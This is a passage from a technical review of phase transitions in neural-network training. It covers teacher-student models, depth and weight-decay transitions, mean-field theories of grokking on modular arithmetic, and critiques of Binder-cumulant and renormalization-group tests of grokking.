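f = constant + c₂Δ² − c₃Δ⁴ + Δ²δ − c₁δ²

Here c₂ = 1 − r/r_c and c₃ = r/(12r_c). The minus sign in front of Δ⁴ looks like the recipe for a jump. But δ is not free to vary independently of Δ. Setting the slope of f with respect to δ to zero gives δ = Δ²/(2c₁), and substituting this back leaves

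f = constant + c₂Δ² + (1/(4c₁) − c₃)Δ⁴

At the threshold, c₃ is 1/12 and c₁ is at most 1/2, so the coefficient of Δ⁴ is positive. The transition is therefore continuous, and Δ grows as the square root of r − r_c. This gives β = 1/2, as in the mean-field magnet.

The generalization error, defined as half the average squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs, changes more gradually than Δ. Before the transition it stays on a plateau at 1/4 − 1/(2π), or 0.0908. Just past the transition it falls by Δ²/(4π), which is linear in r − r_c. At T = 0.2, specialization begins at r = 1.83. By r = 1.93, Δ has risen from 0 to about 0.21, but the error has fallen only from 0.0908 to about 0.0874. The error has the same kind of kink at the transition as m² has in the magnet.

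Afanah and Rosenow's formula for Δ² also contains a factor that vanishes as T goes to zero, so the square-root law describes training with some noise. Far beyond the threshold, where data are plentiful, the error falls as T/(2r) for ReLU, and an earlier replica calculation found the same law for the sigmoid. An experimenter therefore can't infer the order of the transition from how the error falls there.

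The theory describes equilibrium, not the path of a training run. It also assumes that all hidden units behave alike and that the replica method's simplest form is valid, which Afanah and Rosenow did not test. The shared exponent of 1/2 is weak evidence of a deeper similarity to magnets, because any Landau expansion in even powers gives that value if the Δ² coefficient changes sign and the Δ⁴ coefficient is positive.

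### Depth and weight decay

The number of layers can change the order of a transition even in a network with no activation function. The control parameter in this case is weight decay, a penalty on large weights added to the loss to limit overfitting.

Take a network with n layers and one weight per layer, all equal to w. It multiplies its input by wⁿ, and the correct answer is to multiply by 1. With weight decay of strength λ, the loss is

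L = ½(1 − wⁿ)² + (nλ/2)w²

The first term is smallest when wⁿ = 1 and the second when w = 0. With one layer the best weight is w = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks smoothly as λ grows and never reaches zero, so there is no transition.

With two layers,

L = ½ − (1 − λ)w² + ½w⁴

This is Landau's expansion for a continuous transition. When λ is above 1, the best weight is zero, so the network's output doesn't depend on its input. Below 1, the output w² equals 1 − λ, so as λ decreases, the output rises linearly from zero and w rises as √(1 − λ).

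With three layers,

L = ½ + (3λ/2)w² − w³ + ½w⁶

Multiplying three weights produces a cubic term in the loss. The coefficient of w² is now positive for every λ above zero, so w = 0 is always a local minimum. Any other minimum must have zero slope, which requires λ = w − w⁴. Its loss equals the loss at w = 0, which is ½, when w³ = ½. The output that minimizes the loss therefore jumps from 0 to 0.5 as λ falls through 0.397.

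For more layers the jump grows, to an output of (n − 2)/(n − 1), and it happens at weaker weight decay.

| Layers of weights n | Hidden layers | Threshold in λ | Output on the learned side | λ at which the learned solution vanishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | none | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0, then rising | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.397 | 0.50 | 0.472 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.272 | 0.67 | 0.385 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.101 | 0.89 | 0.290 |

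The last column gives the limit of hysteresis. If weight decay increases slowly, a trained three-layer network can stay at its nonzero solution past λ = 0.397, until λ = 0.472. By then its output has shrunk to 0.25, and it drops to zero. There is no such limit when weight decay decreases, because w = 0 remains a local minimum down to λ = 0.

The starting weights therefore matter as much as the threshold. At λ = 0.1, a three-layer network trained by gradient descent from w = 0.2 reaches an output of about 0.90. If it starts at w = 0.05, its output falls to zero, even though a much better solution exists. A two-layer network at the same λ reaches 0.90 from any positive start.

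Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, prove the same pattern for linear networks with full weight matrices and random noise in the hidden units. They find no transition without a hidden layer, a continuous one with one hidden layer and a first-order one with two or more. In their experiments, a network with one hidden layer had a transition at a weight decay of about 0.45, close to the predicted value, and its order parameter followed the square-root law. With two hidden layers, the order parameter jumped at a weight decay of about 0.15. They report the same transitions in nonlinear networks of the same depths.

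They classify a transition by the lowest total loss at each λ. This loss cannot jump in a network of finite depth. In the three-layer example, it equals ½ on both sides of the threshold, because the prediction error falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and the penalty rises by the same amount. A plot of the total loss would show only a corner where the output jumps.

These transitions don't need a large number of units. The scalar network has n weights, and its transition is perfectly sharp because the calculation uses the exact minimum of the loss and leaves out noise. Ziyin and Ueda consider this an advantage because their results apply to networks of any size. But it also leaves nothing to measure with finite-size scaling. With one hidden layer, the threshold doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so widening the network would not make it cross. The transition is therefore a poor match for abilities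 that appear as models get larger.

The choice of penalty also affects the transition. Ziyin and Ueda propose replacing the square of the weights with a higher power, n + 1 for n layers of weights. In the three-layer example, the penalty would then grow as w⁴. For small w, the −w³ term would always outweigh the penalty, so the best weight would never be zero and the jump would disappear.

Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, extend the analysis to linear networks with many inputs and outputs. If the inputs and the correct outputs vary along compatible directions, the loss splits into a separate piece for each direction the network can learn. Each piece has the form of the scalar loss, with a strength η that measures how strongly input and output are correlated along that direction. With one hidden layer, a direction becomes learnable when λ falls below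 η, so the strongest directions come first, as in the Boltzmann machine's cascade. For example, if the inputs have equal variance and the strengths are 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, the thresholds for λ are the same three values. Adding a second hidden layer lowers the thresholds to about 0.37, 0.18 and 0.08 and makes every transition a jump.

Ladewig and colleagues also calculated how training slows down at the continuous transitions. Exactly at a threshold, the weight along the critical direction decays only as one over the square root of the training time. At the first-order transitions, they expect noise to carry a network out of a local minimum only rarely.

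The experiments in Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), *Geometry of Learning*, agree with Ziyin and Ueda. When Ersoy and Wiesner raised the weight decay step by step, the error of a network with one hidden layer changed smoothly, while that of a network with two hidden layers jumped. The paper's abstract and the opening of its introduction reverse this result, attributing the first-order transition to networks with one hidden layer and the second-order transition to deeper ones.

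In a repeat of the sweep with a two-hidden-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, a change-detection algorithm marked the onset of learning and four further points. The paper does not interpret what the network learns at each point. A detected change in a single network's accuracy could also be a steep crossover, so the digit experiment is weaker evidence for first-order transitions than the results for linear networks, whose competing minima can be calculated.

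## Mean-field theories of feature learning and grokking

The calculations so far relate a network's final state to the amount of data or weight decay. Grokking also involves training time, because a network that groks fits its training examples early but starts to get unseen examples right only much later.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found the effect in networks trained on small tables of arithmetic. A typical task is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 7 + 8 is 3 modulo 12. With a modulus of 97, the full table has 9,409 sums. The network trains on a random part of the table and has to fill in the rest. Each number is given as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4.

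Their most striking example was division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. The network, a transformer with about 400,000 parameters, fit the training half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It barely generalized before step 100,000, and it needed nearly a million steps to do as well on the other half. The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. On a different table, with 25–30% of the entries used for training, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out entries rose more or less together.

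### What the network learns

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, worked out explicit weights that solve modular addition in a network with one hidden layer whose units square their input. To add a and b modulo p, hidden unit k forms the sum

cos(2πka/p + φ) + cos(2πkb/p + ψ)

and squares it. The square contains twice the product of the two cosines, and that product contains the term cos(2πk(a + b)/p + φ + ψ), which depends only on the sum. The output for a candidate answer q weights this unit by cos(2πkq/p + φ + ψ). Adding up over all units leaves terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − q)/p). These all equal 1 if q is the right answer, and they cancel if it isn't. The other terms have random phases and mostly cancel too.

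Gradient descent found nearly the same solution. The periodic pattern was absent from the weights while the network was only memorizing and formed during the late improvement. This is feature learning, in which training changes what the hidden units compute instead of just recombining what they computed at the start.

A delay before generalization doesn't by itself prove that a network has learned features. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression and Gaussian-process regression, where the features are fixed in advance. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) reports inducing grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminating it on arithmetic tables. The switch to new features and the delay may therefore need separate explanations.

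### An overlap that jumps

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) treat the switch as an equilibrium effect driven by the amount of data, the noise or the width of the network. They train their networks by Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with weight decay and a little random noise added at every step. After enough training, the weights settle into a distribution like that of a magnet's states at a fixed temperature, with the loss and the weight decay together acting as the energy.

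In their first model, a teacher has a hidden direction w* of length 1. If z is the component of the input along w*, the correct answer is

z − 0.3(z³ − 3z)

so it has a linear part and a smaller cubic part. The student has one hidden layer of N units, which Rubin and colleagues call neurons, with an S-shaped activation function. The order parameter is Φ = w·w*, the overlap between the input weights w of a single neuron and the teacher's direction. The control parameter, which they call the effective interaction, is

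u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN)

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of inputs, σ² is the noise variance, and σ_a² sets the scale of the output weights, whose mean square would be σ_a²/N if the network had seen no data. Doubling the data or halving σ² quadruples u, while doubling the number of neurons halves it.

For the spread of input weights used in their experiments, the probability of an overlap Φ is proportional to exp(−dS), with

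S = Φ² − (u/π) · Φ²/(1 + Φ²) · [b − cΦ²/(1 + Φ²)]²

The term Φ² comes from weight decay, and the other terms favor a lower error. The coefficients b and c are the amounts of the linear and cubic parts that the network has not yet learned. S corresponds to the free energy per unit in the Curie-Weiss magnet, and d to the number of units.

Solving these equations for their example shows why Φ jumps. Just before the transition, the network has learned about 70% of the linear part, so b is about 0.29, but almost none of the cubic part, so c is still about −0.3. For small Φ this gives roughly

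S ≈ 0.2Φ² − 0.9Φ⁴ + …

The quartic coefficient is negative, though it would be positive if c were zero. In Landau's theory, a negative quartic coefficient can produce a jump without any cubic term. A neuron that is already somewhat aligned with the linear part can also fit the cubic part, so the reward at first grows faster than Φ².

When u is about 30.2, two new minima become as deep as the one at Φ = 0. Rubin and colleagues place them at roughly ±1, though their formula gives about ±0.7 for these values. With 3,000 examples, 150 inputs, 700 neurons and σ_a² = 8/700, the threshold corresponds to a noise variance of 0.18.

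### The mixed phase

Only a few neurons switch at this point, because each neuron that aligns with the teacher leaves less error for the others to reduce by aligning. If all of them switched at once, the remaining error would be too small to keep them aligned. The network instead settles into a mixed phase, in which some neurons have specialized and others still fluctuate around zero.

Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapour in a shrinking container. Once the pressure is high enough, droplets form, but each droplet lowers the pressure, so more vapour condenses only as the container keeps shrinking. In the network, the share of specialized neurons likewise grows over an interval of u, and the competing minima stay almost equally deep throughout.

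Their second model, based on Gromov's network for modular addition, allows a fuller calculation. Let x be the squared size of a neuron's weights at one frequency k, assumed equal for the two numbers being added. Then

S = x − ua²x² + (γ/3)x³

In this model u = 2σ_a²p²/(Nσ⁴), and a is the size of the remaining error relative to the target, starting at 1. Rubin and colleagues chose the last term, an extra penalty on large weights, to simplify the calculation. Since x is a squared weight, the three terms are a positive second power, a negative fourth power and a positive sixth power of the weight, a combination that can again produce a jump.

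The minimum at zero and the one at positive x are equally deep when ua² = 2√(γ/3). The right-hand side is constant, so the error a must fall as u rises during the mixed phase. Since u is proportional to 1/σ⁴, a is proportional to σ². Because a also equals σ²/(σ² + λ), where λ is proportional to the share of specialized neurons, this share grows linearly as the noise σ² falls.

Rubin and colleagues find that for p = 401, the mixed phase runs from σ² of about 0.227 down to 0.175. The table shows the results of applying the two linear rules to that interval.

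| Noise variance σ² | Neurons specialized at a given frequency | Remaining error a |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.240 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.227 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.214 | 25% | 0.94 |
| 0.201 | 50% | 0.89 |
| 0.188 | 75% | 0.83 |
| 0.175 | 100% | 0.77 |

The paper's own numerical solution ends at 0.7, slightly below this large-size estimate. In both cases the error declines gradually, with a kink where the mixed phase begins, even though each neuron has either switched or not. The first model behaves the same way because the cubic part of its output only begins to approach the teacher's value at the threshold.

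"First order" therefore describes the state of a single neuron. The average over all neurons grows continuously from zero, and so does the network's output. An experimenter who measured only the error would see a kink like that of m² in a magnet, and might well conclude that the transition was continuous. A histogram of the neurons' overlaps would distinguish the two kinds of transition. In a mixed phase, separate peaks grow at a distance from the central one, whereas at a continuous transition the central peak splits and the new peaks move apart gradually.

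Later work has not always kept this distinction. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a discontinuous jump in the order parameter. It also credits Rubin and colleagues with demonstrating hysteresis, but they did not sweep a parameter back and forth to test for it.

### Simulations of the first model

To test the theory, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each size and pooled the overlaps of all their neurons. They changed the width, the number of inputs, the amount of data, the noise and the output scale together, in proportions that kept u constant, which is equivalent to enlarging a magnet at a fixed temperature. As the networks grew, the transition near σ² = 0.18 sharpened and the measured distribution of overlaps moved closer to the predicted one.

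This is evidence of a true transition, but over a modest range. The width varied sixteenfold, from about 88 to 1,400 neurons, while d, which controls the sharpness in exp(−dS), varied only fourfold, from about 53 to 212.

Feature learning also greatly reduced the amount of data needed. With 150 inputs, a network of infinite width, whose features stay fixed, would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part, whereas these networks began to learn it with 3,000 examples. Rubin and colleagues suggest that the easily learned linear part helps the network find the direction that matters. They have not proved that the advantage persists as the number of inputs grows.

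### What the equilibrium theory leaves out

The theory describes networks after training has reached equilibrium, so it doesn't predict how long they take to get there. The formulas become exact only as the size goes to infinity under the scaling above. They also use averages over all possible inputs in place of sums over training examples. Rubin and colleagues write that this "washes out the generalization phenomena associated with Grokking", meaning the gap between performance on training examples and on new ones. In the modular-addition model, the training set is the entire table, so there are no unseen sums.

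A separate experiment therefore used only 600 examples and crossed the transition by narrowing the network from 2,800 to 1,400 and then 700 neurons. The new minima appeared as the network got narrower, and at 700 neurons the test loss dropped sharply late in training. This links the switch in features to the delay, though the experiment tested only three widths.

Adding neurons lowers u, so a larger network moves away from the transition if the other settings stay fixed. This makes the theory awkward to apply to language models, because the 2022 claim was that larger models gain abilities. However, Gromov's explicit solution becomes more accurate with width, so the effect of size may depend on which other settings change with it.

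Ordinary gradient descent can also have a threshold separate from any equilibrium one. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) studied a single neuron trained to find a hidden direction, where the target output is the square of the input's component along that direction. The best efficient algorithm can begin to find the direction with 0.5 examples per input dimension. Gradient descent from random weights needs about 6.0, and well-chosen starting weights reduce that about fivefold.

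Montanari and Wang observed grokking at data ratios above 6.0. In their explanation, the early training steps lead to a region where the loss is almost flat, with a slight downward curvature towards the hidden direction. This curvature weakens as the data ratio approaches 6.0 from above, so the delay before generalization grows. They proved that the curvature has this threshold, but they support its link to late training with a heuristic argument and simulations.

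This explanation doesn't require two competing minima, so a long delay isn't by itself a sign of a first-order transition. Researchers still disagree about what kind of transition grokking is, if any. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), which proposes a finite-size test, cites an account that instead attributes grokking to slow relaxation like that of a glass.

### A mean-field theory that underestimates learning

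Rubin and colleagues' formula for the first model is valid up to the transition and only slightly past it. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, compared theory and experiment well beyond that point. Their main task was sparse parity, in which each input is a list of 35 values of +1 or −1 and the correct answer is the product of four of them. Nothing in the input indicates which four. They trained a network with 512 hidden ReLU neurons by Langevin dynamics.

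The order parameter m is the average of the network's output times the correct answer, which is 0 if it has learned nothing and 1 if it has learned the rule completely. In the basic mean-field theory, every neuron responds to the average output of the others, which leads to an equation of the form

m = (1 − m)G(m)

where G measures how strongly a typical neuron's response correlates with the target. The factor 1 − m is what remains to be learned. In a magnet, each aligned unit encourages the others to align. Here, neurons that have learned the target leave less for the others to do.

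The theory predicts that m stays at zero until there is enough data or little enough noise, and then rises. An infinitely wide network with fixed features would instead improve smoothly with more data, without a transition. Trained networks did show an onset roughly where the basic theory predicted, but their error then fell much faster than it predicted.

The reason was visible in the weights. Only 9 of the 512 neurons had become strongly correlated with the target, and these had much larger weights on the four relevant inputs than on the other 31. The basic theory treats every neuron as a draw from the same distribution, and the distribution it calculates has too few neurons like these.

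Göring and colleagues call the missing mechanism input feature selection. By chance, some neurons start slightly better aligned with the target and receive larger updates, which align them further. As these neurons fit the target, the remaining error shrinks, so the other neurons get a weaker signal and weight decay keeps them small.

The extended theory includes this by giving each input its own weight penalty, which avoids tracking every pair of neurons. In the basic theory, the penalty has the same strength for all inputs, 35 in this task. In the extended theory, the strength for input j is approximately one over the mean squared weight on that input. If that mean square rises from 1/35 to 0.5, the penalty falls from 35 to about 2 and the weights can grow further, while irrelevant inputs keep a strong penalty.

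With this change, the theory closely matched the error of trained networks across ten training-set sizes and seven noise levels. It also reproduced a range in which moderate noise reduces the amount of data needed. The theory is still mean-field, but it has an extra average for every input.

The correction matters more as the number of irrelevant inputs grows. For d inputs, of which k are relevant, Göring and colleagues calculate that the largest noise variance at which learning can begin is proportional to 1/√(dk) in the basic theory and 1/√k in the extended one. With k fixed, going from 35 inputs to 3,500 would lower the basic threshold tenfold and leave the extended one unchanged. The proof assumes unlimited data and that the weights on relevant inputs already have a small advantage, so it explains how that advantage grows but not how it first arises.

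The basic theory fails for this network because an average over 512 neurons is a poor description when nine of them do most of the computation. It fails for a different reason in magnets with only local interactions, since this network is fully connected.

Göring and colleagues derive equations that imply a continuous transition in the noise, although they describe networks as aligning "abruptly" with the target. With unlimited data, the basic theory has exactly one nonzero solution for m below the critical noise, and this solution shrinks to zero at the threshold. The transition is continuous for these ReLU neurons but discontinuous for the S-shaped neurons that Rubin and colleagues study. Committee machines show the same pattern, although the two papers also study different tasks.

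The experiments can't determine the order of the transition. The training sets increase in steps such as 100, 500, 750 and 1,000 examples, so a steep rise and a jump would look much the same. Each task also used only one network width, which rules out a finite-size test, and the sharp threshold in the mean-field equations can't replace that test. The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer. Göring and colleagues expect the extra penalties to work best when a few inputs determine the answer.

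## Finite-size and renormalization tests of grokking

Mean-field theories of grokking give sharp thresholds partly because they treat networks as infinitely large. Researchers can test whether real networks have a transition with a sequence of checks that physicists use on simulated magnets. If there is a transition, the change should sharpen as the system grows. Curves for different sizes should then cross at a single value of the control parameter, and the peak in the susceptibility should keep growing with size. It makes sense to ask whether the transition is continuous or first-order only after these checks. Two papers from 2026 apply much of this sequence to modular addition, and one deserves much more confidence than the other.

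### Binder cumulants

The crossing test relies on a quantity that the physicist Kurt Binder introduced in 1981. For an order parameter m, the Binder cumulant is

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets average over many snapshots of the system. It depends on the shape of the distribution of m but not on its width. Far above the critical temperature, m follows a normal distribution around zero, for which ⟨m⁴⟩ = 3⟨m²⟩², so U = 0. Far below it, m is always close to one of two opposite values, ⟨m⁴⟩ equals ⟨m²⟩², and U = 2/3.

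At the critical temperature of the Curie-Weiss magnet, the distribution of mN^(1/4) has the same shape for every large N, and U is 0.27. Slightly above that temperature, U is closer to 0 in a larger magnet than in a smaller one, and slightly below it, U is closer to 2/3 in the larger magnet. The curves for all sizes therefore cross at the critical temperature, so an experimenter can find it without knowing any exponents. If the curves have no common crossing, the change may be only a crossover, as *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) points out. The test also needs an order parameter that averages to zero in the disordered state. In a magnetic field, the average of m is never zero, so U approaches 2/3 at every temperature as the magnet grows, and the curves no longer separate two phases.

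U can also give evidence about the order of the transition. If a system near a first-order transition spends a small fraction w of its time in an ordered state and the rest near m = 0, U is about 1 − 1/(3w), which is −5.7 for w = 0.05. This holds until w is so small that ordinary fluctuations around zero contribute as much to the average of m² as the ordered state does. Those fluctuations shrink as the system grows, so the minimum of U becomes more negative in proportion to the volume.

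A negative dip in U is weak evidence of a first-order transition on its own. In *Ashkin-Teller criticality and pseudo first-order behavior in a frustrated Ising model*, Jin, Sen and Sandvik (2011) studied an Ising magnet whose first- and second-neighbour interactions compete. Earlier researchers had simulated this magnet, found two peaks in its energy distribution, and inferred a first-order transition for coupling ratios up to at least 0.9. Jin and colleagues found the same double peaks, and negative dips in U, in the four-state Potts model on a square lattice, which has a continuous transition. They concluded that the competing magnet's transition is first-order only up to a ratio of about 0.67. They also found that where the transition is first-order but weak, the dip grows much more slowly than the volume at any size they could simulate.

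*Hilbert Space Fragmentation and Ashkin-Teller Criticality in Fluctuation Coupled Ising Models* (2019) accepts a dip as confirmation of a first-order transition only if its depth diverges with the volume. *The SU(N) Heisenberg model on the square lattice* (2008) describes a quantum magnet with a slightly negative dip that stops deepening as the lattice grows. The distribution of the magnet's order parameter also has a single peak, and the paper concludes that the transition is almost certainly continuous.

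### The prime as the size of the system

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, by Yuda Bi and colleagues, applies these tests to small transformers that learn addition modulo a prime p. Bi and colleagues use p as the system size and the training fraction, the share of the p² sums that the network trains on, as the control parameter. They rejected width, depth and parameter count as measures of size because changing them produces a different kind of model. Changing p enlarges the task but keeps the network and training recipe the same.

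Their order parameter describes the hidden layer instead of the answers. They fed held-out sums to a trained network, recorded the activity of its 128 hidden dimensions, and split the variance of that activity into independent directions. The order parameter, which they call the spectral head-tail contrast, is

ln(variance along the five strongest directions / variance along all the others)

The contrast is 0 if the five strongest directions account for half of the variance and 2.2 if they account for 90%. It should be high in a network whose activity is organized around a few periodic patterns, as in Gromov's solution. Bi and colleagues averaged the contrast over the last 40 measurements of each run, so the experiment measures the network's state at the end of training, not how long it took to reach that state.

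The experiment used 50 networks with different random starting weights for each combination of prime and training fraction. Many repetitions are necessary near a threshold. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), which used a network of about 12,000 parameters, found that tiny rounding differences determined whether training succeeded for about a sixth of the sets of starting weights, although the overall success rate hardly changed.

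| | Coarse grid | Dense grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Networks per combination | 50 | 50 |
| Crossing of U | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of unlimited growth | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

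The contrast rose more steeply with the training fraction at larger primes, which is the first requirement for a transition. The curves of U crossed near a training fraction of 0.4 on both grids, with no significant drift as p increased. Two curves can cross more than once, and Bi and colleagues kept only the main group of crossings. Near the crossing, the coarse grid samples only training fractions of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50, so its value of 0.390 is interpolated. The dense grid is better evidence because its crossings are three times closer together.

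To describe how the susceptibility peak grows with p, Bi and colleagues compared a power law, which grows without limit, with a curve proportional to 1 − exp(−bp), which levels off as a crossover should. They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so the difference in AIC depends only on how well they fit. The AIC favored the power law by 11.4 on the coarse grid and 16.8 on the dense one. If each comparison used one peak per prime, the power law's squared error was 2.4 and 16 times smaller, respectively.

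That is strong evidence against this saturating curve, which can never grow faster than in proportion to p. But peaks that rose faster than that for a while and then levelled off would also count against it. Bi and colleagues say that they tested a simple alternative, not every possible crossover. Their primes span less than a factor of eight, so the peaks could still level off at larger primes.

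Bi and colleagues' definition of the susceptibility is also a problem. In a magnet, the susceptibility is proportional to the number of units, N, times the variance of m. At the critical temperature of the Curie-Weiss magnet, the variance shrinks as N^(−1/2), and the susceptibility grows only because of the factor N. Bi and colleagues instead multiply the variance by the number of networks, which is 50 at every prime. The growth in their data is therefore growth in the variance itself, which the standard theory doesn't predict for an order parameter with a fixed range. Their contrast has no upper limit, and its variance could increase just because the well-organized networks reach higher values at larger primes. The growth is compatible with a transition, but it is weaker evidence for one than the AIC differences suggest.

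The crossings have a similar weakness. A magnet's symmetry fixes where m = 0 is, but the zero of the contrast is just the point at which five directions hold half the variance. Moving the zero changes U. A quantity with a normal distribution around 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gives U = 0.65, and subtracting 1 from every value gives U = 0. Because their contrast doesn't average zero, Bi and colleagues call U "Binder-like" and ignore its absolute values. They argue, correctly, that crossings remain meaningful if the whole distribution of the contrast depends on size and training fraction through a single combination of the two, but this condition is hard to check on this range of primes. When they tried to fit exponents, estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which primes they compared, and one attempt to collapse the curves fitted so well that they suspected overfitting.

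Some of the paper's checks support the result. Subtraction and multiplication on the coarse grid also produced crossings, at somewhat larger training fractions. Their AIC differences were 9.2 and 8.7. Counting three leading directions instead of five made little difference, but counting ten weakened the separation.

### Continuous or first-order?

Bi and colleagues leave open whether the transition is continuous or first-order, and results from the two grids differ. On the coarse grid, the lowest value of U extrapolates to about zero, which weakly suggests a continuous transition. On the dense grid, U became negative at the two largest primes, 307 and 397, as it would near a first-order transition. But the contrasts of the 50 networks formed a single peak in every case they examined, with no sign of the two separate groups expected at a first-order transition.

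Fifty networks are a small sample for estimating U, because its fourth power gives outliers enormous weight. If 49 values followed a normal distribution around zero and the fiftieth were four standard deviations away, U would fall from 0 to about −0.6. A first-order transition should produce a dip that deepens without limit, so extrapolating to a finite value such as −0.67 isn't a decisive test for one either.

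A single peak also doesn't rule out the first-order transition that Rubin and colleagues predicted. In their mixed phase, every network contains some neurons that have jumped and some that haven't, so 50 networks could have similar contrasts and form a single peak.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues on other grounds that grokking is a first-order transition. It builds on Ziyin and Ueda's result that weight decay can cause jumps, and proposes that a network stays trapped in a poor state until the randomness of training carries it over a barrier. Deliberately trapped networks reproduced the typical features of grokking. This shows that trapping can delay generalization, but not that it causes the delay in ordinary runs on modular addition.

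### Merging neurons into blocks

In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) construct a renormalization group for grokking and use it to calculate the five standard critical exponents. Their network has one hidden layer of 500 neurons that square their input, as in Gromov's work, and it learns addition modulo 97 from half of the table of sums. They trained 30 copies, and all of them reached 99% accuracy on unseen sums between epochs 170 and 182. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which here involves a single weight update, so grokking was much faster than in Power and colleagues' network, where it took nearly a million updates.

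The calculation starts with a dictionary between magnet and network.

| Magnet | Network |
| --- | --- |
| Spin | squared length of one neuron's weights |
| Magnetization | sum of these over all 500 neurons |
| Inverse temperature | training epoch |
| Magnetic field | weight decay, measured from its usual value of 15 |
| Susceptibility | variance of the sum over the 30 runs |
| Heat capacity | variance of the loss over the 30 runs |

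Weight decay resembles a field because it adds a term proportional to the sum of squared weights to the loss. The link between epoch and temperature is looser, based on a formal similarity between gradient descent near a minimum and an equation from quantum mechanics in which time corresponds to inverse temperature. Chen and colleagues state that trained networks are not samples from thermal equilibrium and that every entry in the dictionary is a working definition.

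Kadanoff's blocking requires neighbours, but the neurons in a hidden layer have no positions. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated a coupling for every pair of neurons from the second derivative of the loss. The coupling is strong if two neurons respond to the same sums and push the output in similar directions. They then used the Fiedler vector, a standard tool from graph theory, to arrange the neurons on a line so that strongly coupled ones tend to be close together.

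They merged 500 neurons in adjacent pairs to form 250 blocks, and summed the couplings between each pair of blocks. To keep the result manageable, they used only two numbers, the average coupling between nearest neighbours and between second neighbours on the line. They calculated both numbers before and after blocking for 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay, and fitted a linear formula for calculating the new values from the old ones.

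In this formula, a small change in the two couplings is multiplied at each step by 1.57 along one direction and by −1.62 along another. Chen and colleagues identified the first direction with the field and the second with temperature. With blocks two neurons wide, the growth exponents are w = log₂ 1.57 = 0.652 for the field and y = log₂ 1.62 = 0.692 for temperature. Kadanoff's relations in one dimension give all five critical exponents from these, including β = (1 − w)/y = 0.503 and ν = 1/y = 1.444.

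They also estimated each exponent directly from the training runs. They put the transition at epoch 145, where average accuracy on unseen sums rises fastest.

| Exponent | From blocking | Direct | Data for the direct value | Mean-field | Ising, 2D | Ising, 3D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α | 0.556 | 0.549 | epochs 107–133 | 0 | 0 | 0.110 |
| β | 0.503 | 0.545 | epochs 180–256 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.326 |
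| γ | 0.438 | 0.480 | epochs 153–171 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.237 |
| ν | 1.444 | 1.400 | seven values of p | 0.5 | 1 | 0.630 |
| δ | 1.870 | 2.001 | epoch 145, several weight decays | 3 | 15 | 4.79 |

The two sets of values agree to within 10%, but neither resembles a known Ising transition. Of the five exponents, only β is close to its mean-field value, while γ is less than half its mean-field value and ν is almost three times its mean-field value. β alone might suggest that grokking is a mean-field Ising transition, but the other four exponents rule that out. The exponents could still belong to some other universality class, if they are critical exponents at all.

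### Do the exponents survive a closer look?

The direct estimate of β uses epochs 180 to 256, which are 24% to 77% past the supposed transition. Nearly every run had already reached 99% accuracy by then. A critical exponent describes behavior close to the threshold, and this far away even the Curie-Weiss magnet, a mean-field model with an exponent of 0.5, gives a different value. When its inverse temperature rises from 1.24 to 1.77 times the critical value, its magnetization m rises from 0.70 to 0.93. A power law in the distance from the critical value, fitted through these two points, has an exponent of 0.24.

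Conversely, a process with no transition can give the right exponent. The total squared weight is never zero, so Chen and colleagues subtract its value at epoch 145, which would make any smooth curve zero at that epoch. Suppose the squared weight relaxes exponentially towards a final value, with a time constant of 58 epochs. A power law drawn between epochs 180 and 256 then has an exponent of 0.55, almost the same as the direct estimate.

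The susceptibility doesn't peak at epoch 145 either. It peaks at epoch 118 and falls throughout the 27 epochs before the claimed transition. In a finite system the peak may lie some distance from the true threshold, but then one has to show that the gap closes as the system grows. The estimate of γ also depends heavily on which epoch is taken as the centre. Between epochs 153 and 171, the distance from epoch 145 more than triples, while the distance from epoch 118 grows by only about half. The same decline in susceptibility that gives γ = 0.48 when centred on epoch 145 would give about 1.4 when centred on epoch 118.

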